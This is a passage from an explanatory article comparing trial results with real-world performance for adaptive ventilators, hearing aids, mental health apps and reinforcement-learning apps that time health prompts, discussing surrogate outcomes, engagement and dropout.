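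The death rate was about three times as high with a fixed base pressure as with an automatic one (hazard ratio 3.07, interval 1.22 to 7.74). The hazard ratio was 1.92 for the older type of algorithm compared with the newer, but the interval (0.77 to 4.84) included 1, which would mean no difference. All ten regular users of the older algorithm also had a fixed base pressure, so the study could not separate the effects of the two features. Sun and colleagues write that their results cannot justify bringing the treatment back for these patients.

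### What carries over to a new algorithm

Adaptive servo-ventilators share a purpose but can use different algorithms. SERVE-HF tested one algorithm, with one set of default pressures, in one kind of patient. How far its result applies to other machines depends on what caused the deaths. If the breathing pattern is protective, any treatment that removes it is suspect, including ventilators that use gentler pressure and implants that stimulate the nerve to the diaphragm. If the cause was too much pressure or air, a machine with lower settings might be safe, as might the original machine with its settings changed.

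Because the cause is unknown, experts still disagree. An editorial published with SERVE-HF, quoted by the limbic, advised against using any such machine in these patients outside clinical trials until researchers knew whether the specific device had caused the harm. Huljev Šipoš and colleagues suggest that the harm may have been limited to an older generation of machines. Chandrasekara and Naughton, writing in the same month of 2026, see no strong basis for recommending the treatment in patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

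The SERVE-HF result also shouldn't be generalized to other patients. People like those in the trial make up only about 6 to 14% of adaptive servo-ventilation users, according to figures cited by Jaffuel and colleagues, and patients with stronger hearts can still receive it. ADVENT-HF's result applies only to the Philips algorithm and the pressures used in that trial, so it doesn't show that all adaptive servo-ventilators are safe.

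The number of breathing pauses, a surrogate outcome, doesn't show which versions of an algorithm are safe. Both algorithms cut pauses to fewer than seven an hour, so by that measure the one that raised the death rate looks nearly as good as the one that may not have. Telling them apart requires comparing deaths, which takes a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase like the one in SERVE-HF, researchers would need to record about 515 deaths. ADVENT-HF recorded 164, including those among patients with obstructive apnea. Nobody could run such a trial for every software update, so regulators have to decide which changes to an algorithm need new clinical evidence.

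## Hearing aids that adjust to background noise

Hearing aids are much easier to test than ventilators, because one person can wear two versions for a few weeks each and the trial doesn't need to measure deaths. A single trial can also test the same people with the same devices in the laboratory and in daily life. When researchers in Iowa did this, expensive hearing aids performed better than cheaper ones in the laboratory but showed no clear advantage in daily life.

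### How a hearing aid responds to noise

A hearing aid that amplifies everything makes noise louder along with speech. Modern hearing aids therefore continuously sort incoming sound into classes. One recent model uses six: speech in quiet, speech in noise, noise, music, car and quiet. The class and the noise level help determine how strongly two features act.

Directional microphones reduce sound from behind or beside the wearer. In the simplest design, each hearing aid has a front and a rear microphone and subtracts one signal from the other:

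output = front signal − rear signal delayed by T

If the microphones are 12 millimeters apart, sound takes about 35 microseconds to travel between them. Noise from directly behind reaches the rear microphone first. If the hearing aid delays the rear signal by 35 microseconds, it lines up with the front signal, and subtracting one from the other cancels the noise. Speech from the front reaches the front microphone first, so the signals don't line up and much of the speech remains. With no delay, the subtraction cancels sound from the sides instead. An adaptive microphone keeps adjusting the delay to cancel the strongest noise, and advanced versions do this separately at different frequencies or combine the microphones on both ears.

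Noise reduction splits sound into frequency bands, called channels, and turns down those in which noise dominates. This can make listening more comfortable, but it cannot separate speech from noise within a channel. If the speech is at 60 decibels (dB) and the noise at 65, turning the channel down by 6 dB leaves them at 54 and 59, so the noise is still 5 dB louder. As this would suggest, *Influences of noise reduction on speech intelligibility, listening effort, and sound quality*, a laboratory study of people with severe to profound hearing loss, found that noise reduction lowered listening effort and improved sound quality without reducing intelligibility.

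Both features normally follow fixed rules, so the algorithm is locked. The closed loop is also much weaker than in a pump or a brain stimulator, because a hearing aid can't make a restaurant quieter, although its wearer can move to another table.

Laboratories usually measure the benefit by the signal-to-noise ratio, the level of the speech minus the level of the noise. The listener repeats sentences played in noise. Each sentence is harder to hear after a correct answer and easier after a mistake, so the test settles near the ratio at which the listener understands half of the sentences. A lower ratio is better, so someone who needs 2 dB with one hearing aid and −1 dB with another gains 3 dB from the second. The speech usually comes from in front and the noise from elsewhere, which suits a directional microphone. *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*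 notes that the benefit depends on where the speech and the noise are in relation to the listener.

### The Iowa trial

Wu, Stangl and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy and Effectiveness of Advanced Hearing Aid Directional and Noise Reduction Technologies*, tested two hearing aid models from one manufacturer in 54 older adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. Participants were aged 65 to 88 and came from cities, towns and farms in Iowa and Illinois, according to Picou and Ricketts (2019), in *Vanderbilt Audiology Journal Club*. The basic model cost $1,500 a pair and the premium model $5,000. Both had adaptive directional microphones and noise reduction. The premium model also had more channels, microphones that worked together across both ears, a mode that searched for speech from other directions, and extra processing for echoes, wind and sudden sounds.

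Each participant wore each model for five weeks with these features on and five weeks with them off. The trial was single-blind. To keep participants from guessing which model they had, the researchers told them nothing about the technology and gave them little training in the features. This may have reduced the premium model's benefit at home, because wearers had to switch on the speech-seeking mode by hand.

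The team measured speech understanding, listening effort, sound quality, the ability to tell where sounds came from (localization), and satisfaction. It used laboratory tests, questionnaires about the whole period, and momentary surveys on a smartphone. Scollie and Saleh (2020), in *High versus Low Technology Hearing Aids*, give some of the detail behind the laboratory results:

| Laboratory outcome | Features on, compared with off | Premium, compared with basic |
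|---|---|---|
| Speech understanding | Better | Better |
| Localization | Better | Better |
| Listening effort | Better | No difference on most measures |
| Sound quality | Better | No difference on most measures, but better in wind |

*Results from Wu and colleagues, with the details on effort and sound quality for premium devices from Scollie and Saleh.*

In both the momentary surveys and the questionnaires, participants were more satisfied in daily life with the features on than off. Neither measure gave strong evidence that the premium model or its features were better than the basic ones. The basic technology's benefit in the laboratory therefore also appeared in daily life, but the premium technology's additional benefit did not.

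Other trials found little advantage for premium devices in daily life. Plyler (2023), in *20Q*, describes an earlier one in Memphis, in which 45 adults wore basic and premium hearing aids from two manufacturers, each for a month. Outcomes at home were similar, but so were most laboratory results. A randomized trial in Iowa and Tennessee, *Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes* (2025), also found similar outcomes with high-end and low-end devices. The researchers cautioned that many low-end devices now include features once considered advanced, according to HearingTracker, a trade site.

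In the Iowa trial, the same people wore the same hearing aids in the laboratory and at home, so the mix of users cannot explain the gap between the two sets of results. Participants also knew in both settings that researchers were studying them. But the listening situations differed, and researchers measured benefit mostly with test scores in the laboratory and with ratings at home. Either difference could hide a real advantage. The advantage may also have been too small to notice, or the advanced processing may have distorted the sound enough to offset it, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

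### Too few noisy moments

The best-supported explanation is that the participants seldom needed the premium features. They reported noisy or very noisy situations only 10.9% of the time. If a feature raised satisfaction by one point on a ten-point scale in noise and did nothing elsewhere, the average across all surveys would rise by only 0.11 points. Analyzing only the surveys from noisy situations would show the full one-point increase, but with about a ninth of the surveys, the margin of error would be about three times as wide.

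Schinkel-Bielefeld, Ritslev and Lelic (2023), in *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids*, checked how often people meet the conditions in which their hearing aids do badly. Seventeen experienced users rated the same hearing aids on the same scales during two weeks of daily life and then in the laboratory, at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to +20 dB. They used the full range of the scales for satisfaction and speech understanding in the laboratory, but their daily-life ratings clustered near the top. The signal-to-noise ratios at which they rated the hearing aids poorly in the laboratory occurred in less than 10% of the speech situations they met in daily life.

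That figure came from the hearing aids' own estimates, which they typically sent every few seconds while connected to a phone, even when the wearer was not answering a survey. People ignoring their phones in noisy places therefore doesn't fully explain the shortage of difficult situations. However, the study was small, and some of its researchers worked for WS Audiology, a hearing aid manufacturer.

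It is unclear whether the participants rarely encountered noisy situations or avoided them. If they avoided them, how well a hearing aid works can affect where its wearer goes, and therefore which sounds it has to adjust to. Someone with a weaker hearing aid might leave a noisy party early, while someone with a better one stays. Both would report hearing well, so the surveys would show no difference between the devices. To detect this benefit, researchers would have to record where people go as well as how well they hear there.

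Some field studies did find an advantage. Plyler and colleagues ran two trials in Tennessee, one with experienced users and one with new users. They programmed the same device as either a basic or a premium model, so comfort and appearance could not affect the comparison. Most outcomes were similar, but in both trials participants accepted more background noise with the premium version and were more satisfied with it for speech in large groups. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced both differences twice. The devices also logged their surroundings, and people in more demanding environments tended to prefer the premium version.

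Schinkel-Bielefeld and colleagues also cite a field study by Andersson and colleagues, in which directional microphones and noise management helped mainly in situations that the hearing aid classified as speech or speech in noise. Such results are consistent with the technology working at home, but only in certain places.

### Are self-ratings too coarse?

The ratings in the Iowa trial detected the difference between having the features on and off, but they may have missed the smaller difference between basic and premium. The trial also could not show which kind of self-report was more sensitive, because their questions differed. The satisfaction questionnaire had 15 items, while the momentary survey had only one question about satisfaction.

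In a later trial, Wu, Stangl and colleagues (2020, *Comparison of In-Situ and Retrospective Self-Reports on Assessing Hearing Aid Outcomes*) had 39 older adults wear a prototype and a commercial hearing aid for four weeks each. Momentary surveys and a questionnaire at the end of each period used the same questions and response scales. The commercial device scored better on benefit, remaining difficulty and satisfaction in the momentary surveys, but significantly better only on satisfaction in the questionnaire. The correlations between the two kinds of report ranged from 0.28 to 0.58, so people who gave high ratings in the moment did not always do so afterwards.

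This suggests that questionnaires alone can miss real differences, but the trial was an easy test for momentary surveys. The prototype had no system to suppress feedback, the whistling that occurs when a hearing aid picks up its own output. Wearers could notice that fault in a quiet kitchen as well as in a restaurant. The prototype also arrived late, so 37 of the 39 participants wore the commercial device first, and the order may have affected the results.

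Laboratory tests can be less sensitive than users' own reports. *Hearing aids reduce self-perceived difficulties in noise for listeners with normal audiograms* (2024) reports a double-blind study of 27 adults who had trouble hearing in noise despite normal results on a standard hearing test. Some wore hearing aids with mild amplification and directional processing, and the others wore devices that provided neither. Participants with the working devices reported less difficulty, but the laboratory tests showed no benefit.

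Asking people which hearing aid they prefer is not a reliable way to find out how well its algorithm handles noise. In a study that Scollie and Saleh presented, 23 people tried a basic and a premium model for three weeks each. The two performed about equally in the laboratory, yet only four people preferred the basic one. Those who chose the premium model gave more weight to phone controls, streaming and other conveniences, according to Plyler.

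### More realistic test scenes

The laboratory scene may have been too artificial. Standard tests often play steady noise with the same mix of frequencies as speech, while a real café has echoes, clattering dishes and other conversations. Listeners in a café can also watch a speaker's lips, which may leave less for the hearing aid to improve.

Researchers have tried to make laboratory tests more like everyday listening. In a doctoral thesis, Mansour used a spherical array of loudspeakers to reproduce the sound of real places. Smeds, Dahlquist and colleagues (2019) included live conversation and a range of other listening tasks in *LEAP, a new laboratory test for evaluating auditory preference*.

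In October 2026, Jorgensen, Werner and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported a test of whether realistic scenes predict daily experience better, in *Matching laboratory and real-world listening environments with ecological momentary assessment improves prediction*. They studied 51 adults with normal hearing and an average age of 21. None of them wore hearing aids, so the study tested prediction from the laboratory to daily life but did not test any device.

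Participants repeated sentences played over recordings of a church, a café, a dinner party and a food court, and over steady speech-shaped noise. Then, for a week, they received eight phone surveys a day about what they were listening to, what noise was present and how well they understood any speech, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers matched the survey reports to the recordings by type of noise rather than by place. For example, speech mixed with music counted as a dinner party wherever it occurred.

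When the noise types matched, each 1 dB improvement in the laboratory score was associated with a daily rating 0.18 points higher (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.26). The score had essentially no predictive value for daily ratings when the noise types did not match or when the laboratory noise was steady. A separate laboratory measure of listening effort did not significantly predict daily ratings of effort, even when the noise types matched.

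Even the successful prediction was weak. The laboratory score, the type of match and their interaction (the model's fixed effects) together explained 1.1% of the variance in ratings of speech understanding. Including stable differences between individuals raised this to about 25%. The 1.1% is low partly because the model paired every daily rating with all five laboratory scores, only one of which matched. Nearly all the predictive power came from the matched pairs, a fifth of the total, so matched scores alone might explain about 5%.

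The result may also reflect differences between places more than differences between people. The food court was the hardest scene and the church the easiest, both in the laboratory and in daily life. This pattern alone would make laboratory scores look predictive when matched to the same places in daily life. Within each scene, people with better scores tended to report better understanding, but the relationship was statistically significant only for the food court. It remains uncertain how well a realistic test can identify who will struggle in a given place.

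The study also supports the idea that noisy moments are rare. The team chose young adults because older people spend less time in noise, yet only 296 surveys (14%) involved speech in one of the four types of noise. Three participants never reported such a moment. A more realistic laboratory could improve estimates of how much a hearing aid helps in a food court, but predicting how much it would help a particular buyer would also require knowing how often that person goes to one.

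## Mental health apps in trials and in public release

A mental health app delivers treatment only when someone opens it, unlike a hearing aid, which processes sound whenever it is worn. Many people who install such an app stop using it within weeks, so the benefit depends heavily on how much of the treatment they use.

A digital therapeutic is software meant to treat a disorder rather than track it or give general advice. In the United States, some need FDA authorization and a prescription. In October 2026, the agency cleared Motivista, a smartphone treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Kuntz cites strong patient engagement and late-stage trial results in support of the decision. But engagement in a trial has often been a poor predictor of engagement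 after release.

MoodGYM, myCompass and Step-by-Step all have data from both trials and public use. They deliver fixed lessons, unlike some newer apps, which hold conversations or learn when to send a prompt. If people use one of these three programs less at home than in a trial, the reason can't be that an algorithm adapted to them differently. The remaining explanations are observation effects and distribution shift.

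### An attention game that adjusts its difficulty

EndeavorRx is an adaptive video game made by Akili for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The FDA authorized it in June 2020. The child tilts a tablet or phone to steer past obstacles and taps on targets, and the algorithm makes the game harder or easier to keep the child's performance within preset bounds. This is a closed loop, because the difficulty affects how well the child plays next. Children are supposed to play for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

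*A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (Kollins et al., 2020) reports the Akili-funded pivotal trial of EndeavorRx. Researchers at 20 American institutions evaluated 857 children aged 8 to 12 and randomly assigned 180 to EndeavorRx and 168 to a control game. The trial was double-blind. None of the enrolled children were taking ADHD medication, and all had scored poorly on the Test of Variables of Attention, a 20-minute computer test with measures like response times and lapses of attention. Most of the children turned away had not scored badly enough on this test, according to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *DEN200026 · Akili Interactive Labs, Inc.* (2020).

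The main outcome was the score on the same computer test, which rose by an average of 0.93 points with EndeavorRx and 0.03 with the control game. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3.15, so the difference was roughly 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect. PsychiatryOnline reports that 47% of the EndeavorRx group improved significantly, compared with 32% of the control group. The control group's average barely changed, so there was little sign of regression to the mean. The control game lacked the adaptive algorithm but also used different stimuli, so the trial could not show whether the adaptation helped.

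According to the FDA's summary, the groups showed no statistically meaningful difference on seven scales that parents and clinicians filled in, although some averages favored EndeavorRx. The computer test is therefore a surrogate outcome whose link to daily life is uncertain. A child might get better at responding quickly to a screen without becoming easier to teach. The FDA authorized the game to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing" and warned that typical symptoms such as hyperactivity might not improve.

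Some evidence is more favorable. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorized psychiatric software, cites a meta-analysis of therapeutic games, including EndeavorRx, that covered 14 trials and 1,183 participants. Parents and teachers reported improvement relative to the control groups, though medication worked better. The games differ in their algorithms and tasks, so the pooled result is only indirect evidence about EndeavorRx.

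### What happened after the EndeavorRx trial

Children in the pivotal trial played an average of 83 of the 100 expected sessions. Much less is known about ordinary use. From April to August 2020, a pandemic policy allowed Akili to offer the game directly to families. Strouss Palko (2022), in *Learnings from DTC Launch of a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD*, counted 446 activations. Of those children, 419 started the treatment and 357 played at least one full mission, which takes about five minutes, or a fifth of the recommended daily play. About 20% of the families who activated the game therefore never completed a mission.

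Strouss Palko, who worked for Akili, wrote that compliance "varied" from compliance in the trials but gave no figure. Parents reported improvement on six of eight questions about their child's thinking. There was no control group, so their answers could reflect the game, the passing of time or their own hopes.

Akili later sold a nonprescription version for adults. People downloaded it almost 126,000 times, but it had only 4,170 active subscribers, about 3%, according to pharmaphorum's *Akili exits the prescription DTx market, slashing staff*. The 3% isn't comparable with the 83% in the children's trial, because downloading an app takes only a moment and many people may have left because of the subscription price. Akili has also set up a registry to follow children who use EndeavorRx in routine care (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *EndeavorRx® Prospective Product Registry ("Expedition EndeavorRx")*),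 which should provide a better comparison.

The adaptive algorithm might discourage some children, because it regulates how well they play but not whether they want to keep playing. Ann Childress, a psychiatrist who worked on two of Akili's studies, told PsychiatryOnline that the game stays challenging and does not suit children who are easily frustrated. In the pivotal trial, 3% of the EndeavorRx group became more easily frustrated. In a second study, with two months of play, 13% did (27 of 206 children), and three of them quit because of it. A parent who has agreed to take part in a trial may coax a frustrated child to continue, but at home the child may just stop, as the wristband's users did when their sessions grew longer. No published figures show how often this happens.

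### The same programs in trials and in public use

Comparisons across several programs give more reliable numbers. Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019), in *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health*, studied unguided programs, which people use without a therapist or helper. They searched Google and Google Play for 20 terms, such as "depression" and "PTSD", and found 293 apps and 62 web programs. They then searched medical databases for papers about each one.

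Of the 249 papers they found, 13 met their criteria, covering seven apps and three web programs. Baumel and colleagues left out studies that paid people to use the program or had staff remind them to. For public use, they obtained data from a web analytics company. They matched each paper's measure, such as sessions per day, minutes per day or visits per month, to the same measure among the public and calculated

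usage ratio = usage reported in the paper ÷ public usage of the same program

Three papers covered ordinary users, with no recruitment or other trial procedures, and their ratios were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27. These ratios would also have been well above 1 if the company's data had badly undercounted public use. In the other ten papers, researchers recruited participants, had contact with them and assessed them before and after. The median ratio across the 11 comparisons in these papers was 4.06. If members of the public opened a program five times a month, trial participants in the median case opened it about 20 times.

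The ratios varied widely, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of 4.49, which is larger than the median. Dividing a trial's usage by four would therefore give only a crude forecast for any single app. The ratio did not depend on symptom severity, the program's cost, the study design or whether assessments took place in person, but with 11 comparisons only a large effect would have been detectable.

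In *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021), Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues made a closer comparison using a single program, myCompass, a free Australian website with 14 short lessons and a tool for tracking moods and habits. It used a questionnaire to suggest what to track, but the lessons were fixed. Trial participants and the public used the same version in the same year, saw the same advice on how often to use it and could set their own automatic reminders. Only the trial participants could contact research staff.

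Over seven weeks, the 231 trial participants averaged 11.3 logins and the 8,391 public users averaged 3.9, a ratio of 2.9. This ratio understates the gap because the trial average includes 73 people who never registered for the program and were counted as having zero logins, while the public average includes only people who registered. The 158 trial participants who registered averaged about 16.5 logins, 4.2 times as many as the public users.

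About 92% of public users logged in roughly twice and completed almost no lessons, while the remaining 8% logged in about 22 times. Among trial participants who registered, 28% were heavy users, with about 36 logins each. The two samples had similar shares of women, and their average ages were only three years apart, so reweighting the trial's results by age and gender would not have predicted the difference in use.

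### How many people keep going

*Beyond the Trial* (Fleming, Bavin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 articles on the use of seven unguided programs for depression, anxiety or low mood after their release. Between 21% and 88% of users made at least minimal use of a program, such as completing one lesson, and between 0.5% and 28.6% completed it or kept using it.

| Program | Public users | What counted as completion or sustained use | Share |
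|---|---|---|---|
| MoodGYM, first version (5 lessons) | 19,607 | Took an optional test at the start of the last lesson | 0.5% |
| MoodGYM, second version, adolescents | 7,207 | Completed all 5 lessons | 2.8% |
| Happify (activities and games) | 720,952 | Completed an assessment at 6 weeks | 3.5% |
| Anxiety Online (12 weeks) | 9,394 | Completed the final assessment | 3.7% |
| CBTPsych (7 lessons) | 267 | Completed all 7 lessons | 19.5% |
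| PTSD Coach (tools used in any order) | 153,834 | Still used the app after 3 months | 28.6% |

*Figures from Fleming and colleagues. User numbers are registrations, downloads or first assessments, depending on the program.*

The lowest and highest figures measure different things. Someone who finished all of MoodGYM but skipped the optional test could count as a dropout, while someone who opened PTSD Coach now and then for three months would count as a sustained user. CBTPsych's good result comes from a small group with a specific need, people who stutter and have social anxiety. They may have been more determined than the average person who finds a website about low mood.

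Trials report much higher figures. A 2025 meta-analysis of 79 trials put average uptake (the share of people who begin) at 92% and average adherence (use as instructed) at 62%. Its estimates of dropout had wide intervals, so the averages don't reliably predict the result of any one trial. The programs and definitions also differ from those in Fleming and colleagues' review, so the gap between 62% and 0.5 to 28.6% suggests a difference between trials and public use but doesn't measure its size. Baumel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same programs in trials and in public use.

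### Step-by-Step in Lebanon

Dropout from the World Health Organization's Step-by-Step program was similar in trials and in public use. The program treats depression with a five-week illustrated story and exercises such as slow breathing and planning small activities. The lessons are fixed, but a trained non-specialist can provide about 15 minutes of support a week by phone or message. Researchers tested the program in two main randomized trials in Lebanon, one with Syrian refugees and one with Lebanese residents, and concluded that it was effective.

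The Lebanese government then ran a public pilot from April 2021 to October 2022, which Abi Ramia, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *From research to real-life implementation*, evaluated. The dropout rate depends heavily on where the counting starts:

| Stage | People | Share who did not complete the program |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first questionnaires | 1,942 | 85% |
| Finished the introduction | 1,166 | 75% |
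| Began session 1 | 1,084 | 73% |
| Began the second part of session 1 | 776 | 62% |
| Went on to session 2 | 560 | 47% |
| Completed at least four of the five sessions | 295 | |

*Numbers of people from Abi Ramia and colleagues; some of the percentages are calculated from them.*

Abi Ramia and colleagues define starters as the 776 people who reached the second part of session 1, which gives the headline dropout rate of 62%. One of the Lebanese trials had reported dropout of about 60% among starters, even though it paid participants and followed them up. If both studies counted starters the same way, the trial predicted dropout in public use very well. The 85% figure is more useful to a clinic that wants to know how many of the people it refers will finish.

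Among the 355 people who repeated the depression questionnaire about eight weeks after signing up, the average score fell from 18.4 to 11.5 on a 0–27 scale. Anxiety and daily functioning also improved. Abi Ramia and colleagues conclude that the program remained effective in routine care, but acknowledge that studies without a control group tend to overestimate effects.

The 6.9-point fall cannot all be attributed to the program, because only people who scored at least 10 could join, and natural recovery and regression to the mean would have lowered many of their scores anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that similar people improve by 4 points in eight weeks without treatment. The program would then account for 2.9 points among the 355, assuming they were no more likely to recover than anyone else. If the other 1,587 people got no benefit, the average effect across everyone who signed up would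 be 2.9 × 355 ÷ 1,942, or about 0.5 points. Some people who dropped out probably did benefit, but the pilot's data are consistent with both an average effect of half a point and a much larger one.

The two randomized trials therefore remain the best evidence that Step-by-Step works. Among people who stayed in the pilot long enough to answer, 41% saw their depression scores fall by more than half, close to the 46.5% in the trial with Lebanese residents. Full remission was less common, at 19% compared with 26%. The pilot provides little evidence about refugees, because only 11% of the people who gave their nationality were Syrian. This was partly because most users found the program through social media and many refugees had limited internet access or shared their phones.

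### Payment, reminders, contact and motivation

Trials differ from public release in several ways at once. Comparing the studies helps to narrow down which differences matter:

| Comparison | Difference in use | What the research setting added |
|---|---|---|
| Baumel and colleagues, ordinary users | Ratios of 0.84 to 1.27 | No trial procedures |
| Baumel and colleagues, recruited participants | Median ratio of 4.06 | Recruitment, staff contact and assessments |
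| myCompass | Ratio of 2.9, or 4.2 among those who registered | Recruitment, screening, assessments and access to staff |
| Step-by-Step | Dropout of 60% in the trial and 62% in public | Payment and follow-up, with helpers available in both settings |

Payment for use and reminders from staff can't explain the fourfold gap, because Baumel and colleagues excluded studies that used them. Participants in the remaining studies may still have received money for filling in questionnaires. In trials that do pay for use or send reminders, the gap could be larger. Payment did not visibly reduce dropout in the Step-by-Step trial, although other differences between the trial and the pilot could have hidden an effect.

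Human contact probably matters more. In a review that Abi Ramia and colleagues cite, 47% of participants completed all the lessons in programs with human support, compared with 29% in programs without it. In the Lebanese pilot, the completion rate was 33% among people who chose phone calls, 15% among those who chose messages and 3% among those who wanted no support. But the people who asked for a weekly call may have been the most motivated, so the calls may not have caused the whole difference.

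If contact matters, that would help explain why Step-by-Step lost about as many people in its trial as after its public release. The helper is part of the program, so support continued after the trial. With an unguided app, the research staff may be the only people who check on users, and their help ends with the study.

The effects of screening and motivation are harder to separate from those of contact. The myCompass trial excluded people with minimal symptoms, who had less reason to return to the site, but the public version was open to them. People who volunteer for research may also be more willing to follow instructions, and Fleming and colleagues suggest that some want to please the researchers or help others. Willingness that predates the trial is a distribution shift, while a wish to please the researchers is an observation effect, and login counts can't separate the two. Volunteering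 doesn't guarantee interest in the app, since almost a third of those assigned to myCompass never registered.

A trial could measure how contact and assessment affect app use by recruiting people in the usual way and randomly assigning half to receive the app with no calls or questionnaires until the end. Any difference in use between the halves, as recorded in the app's logs, would be due to contact and assessment. Any remaining gap between the half without contact and the public would reflect who joins trials and what they know about the study.

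### Does lower use mean less benefit?

People may use an app less and still benefit as much. Some stop because they feel better, and others learn a technique in the first lesson and keep practicing it without the app. One of the helpers in Lebanon said that many people who dropped out after two or three sessions were still doing the exercises. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* describes a long-standing proposal to study people who benefit without following the protocol, instead of treating them as failures.

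How much benefit is lost depends on how the benefit grows with each lesson. Suppose that a full course would lower a depression score by 6 points and that each lesson delivers half of the benefit still to come:

benefit after n lessons = 6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

Someone who completes four lessons gains 5.6 points, and someone who completes one gains 3, so a quarter of the lessons gives more than half the benefit. If the useful techniques came only in the third lesson, someone who completed only one would gain nothing. Someone who never starts gets no benefit in either case.

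The best evidence that trial results carry over to public use comes from MoodGYM. Sanatkar and colleagues cite a comparison in which public users completed fewer lessons than trial participants, but their symptoms improved by a similar amount. Survivor bias weakens this evidence, because MoodGYM measures symptoms at the start of its lessons and so can record a change only in people who come back. Fleming and colleagues report that only 16% of registered users completed two or more depression assessments in the first six months after MoodGYM's launch.

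Studies within trials more often find that people who use a program more also do better. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) collects studies of this link. In a Swedish trial with 57 people, those who completed more lessons had greater improvement in depression. A Swiss trial with 81 people linked more lessons, time, clicks and diary entries to better results for social anxiety. Another Swiss trial, with 70 people, found no link between results and either lessons or time.

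As with the regular ventilator users in Ohio, these links do not show that more use causes better results. People who are already getting better may find it easier to continue, which would exaggerate the effect of use. If people instead leave once they feel well, the heaviest users would be those who are still ill, which would understate the effect and could make the program look useless.

The typical public user of myCompass logged in twice in seven weeks and completed no lessons. Someone who completes two lessons could plausibly get much of the benefit of five, but most people who sign up will probably benefit less than the trial average. That average may still be about right for those who use the program properly.

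Such a program can still be worth releasing, since each extra user costs little. In one 16-month period, 82,159 people registered for MoodGYM. Only 10% completed two or more lessons, but those 8,200 or so people far outnumber the participants in most trials. A small average benefit may justify the cost of an unguided website, but a program with paid helpers, or a prescription game that an insurer pays for with each activation, needs a larger benefit.

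Randomly assigning people to different numbers of lessons would show more directly how much benefit they lose by stopping early. Researchers can also randomize whether an app sends a prompt, and compare what people do with and without one.

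## Phone apps that learn when to send a prompt

A reminder to take a walk is useful only if it arrives when the person can go for one and reminders don't come so often that people ignore them. Some apps learn the timing from how their users respond. The pumps, brain stimulators, ventilators and hearing aids in the earlier cases mostly ran locked algorithms, so a trial could at least test the rule that people would later use. An app that learns may end two identical trials with different rules.

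HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, and Oralytics, which encourages people to brush their teeth, are the best-documented examples. Both are research projects, so neither has a public release to compare with its trials. But each has gone through several rounds of simulation, trial and redesign, which show how well each round prepared the researchers for the next.

### State, action and reward

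Both apps use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error. At each decision point, the algorithm observes the user's situation (the state), chooses what to do (the action) and receives a score for what happens next (the reward). Over time, it favors actions that earned higher rewards in similar states. Its current rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

The table compares HeartSteps, as described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), with Oralytics, as described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

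| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Five a day | Two a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing times |
| State | Such things as time of day, location, weather and recent activity | Time of day, brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether the user opened the app the day before |
| Action | Send a walking suggestion or not | Send a prompt or not |
| Reward | Steps in the next 30 minutes, plus an estimate of the effect on later activity | Brushing score in seconds, minus a cost for prompting too often |

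The last part of each reward is a cost that makes the algorithm account for the harm a prompt can do by making later ones less effective. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of this cost in Oralytics. One applies when someone who already brushes well has had many recent prompts, and the other applies to anyone whose recent prompts exceed a second limit. If the cost were 10 seconds, a prompt that added 6 seconds of brushing would count as a loss of 4 seconds.

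The reward is a surrogate outcome. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that it is often a short-term measure of behavior, and that improving it may not improve lasting health. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis, rewarded its algorithm for engagement with the app and its messages. Such an algorithm could maximize its reward without reducing cannabis use.

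### Randomizing every prompt

In a micro-randomized trial, the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt at each decision point. Researchers then compare what people do after a prompt with what they do without one.

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first HeartSteps trial, which followed 37 adults for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the trial randomized whether the app sent a suggestion, with a 60% chance that it did. That allows up to 210 randomizations per person and 7,770 in all. The researchers counted steps over the half hour after each randomization. The app sent nothing when the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking.

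Because each person provides occasions both with and without a prompt, a trial with 37 people can give a fairly precise estimate, while an ordinary two-arm trial would need many more. But the estimate covers only the immediate effect of one more prompt. It can't show whether people who have the app walk more over the year than people who don't, since everyone in the trial had it. People who join a trial also may not use the app. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* left out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with it.

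In their six-week trial, Klasnja and colleagues found that the suggestions increased walking at first but that the effect faded over time. This pattern is common with health prompts. A one-week trial could therefore find a real effect that would be mostly gone two months later.

Evidence from the fourth HeartSteps trial also suggests a small effect, but less directly, because it comes from a simulation. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, trained a simulator on data from that trial, in which 79 overweight adults in Southern California used the app for a year. They simulated the same weeks with no suggestions and with suggestions at the actual rate of about 2.7 a week. Simulated weekly steps were 0.02% lower with suggestions.

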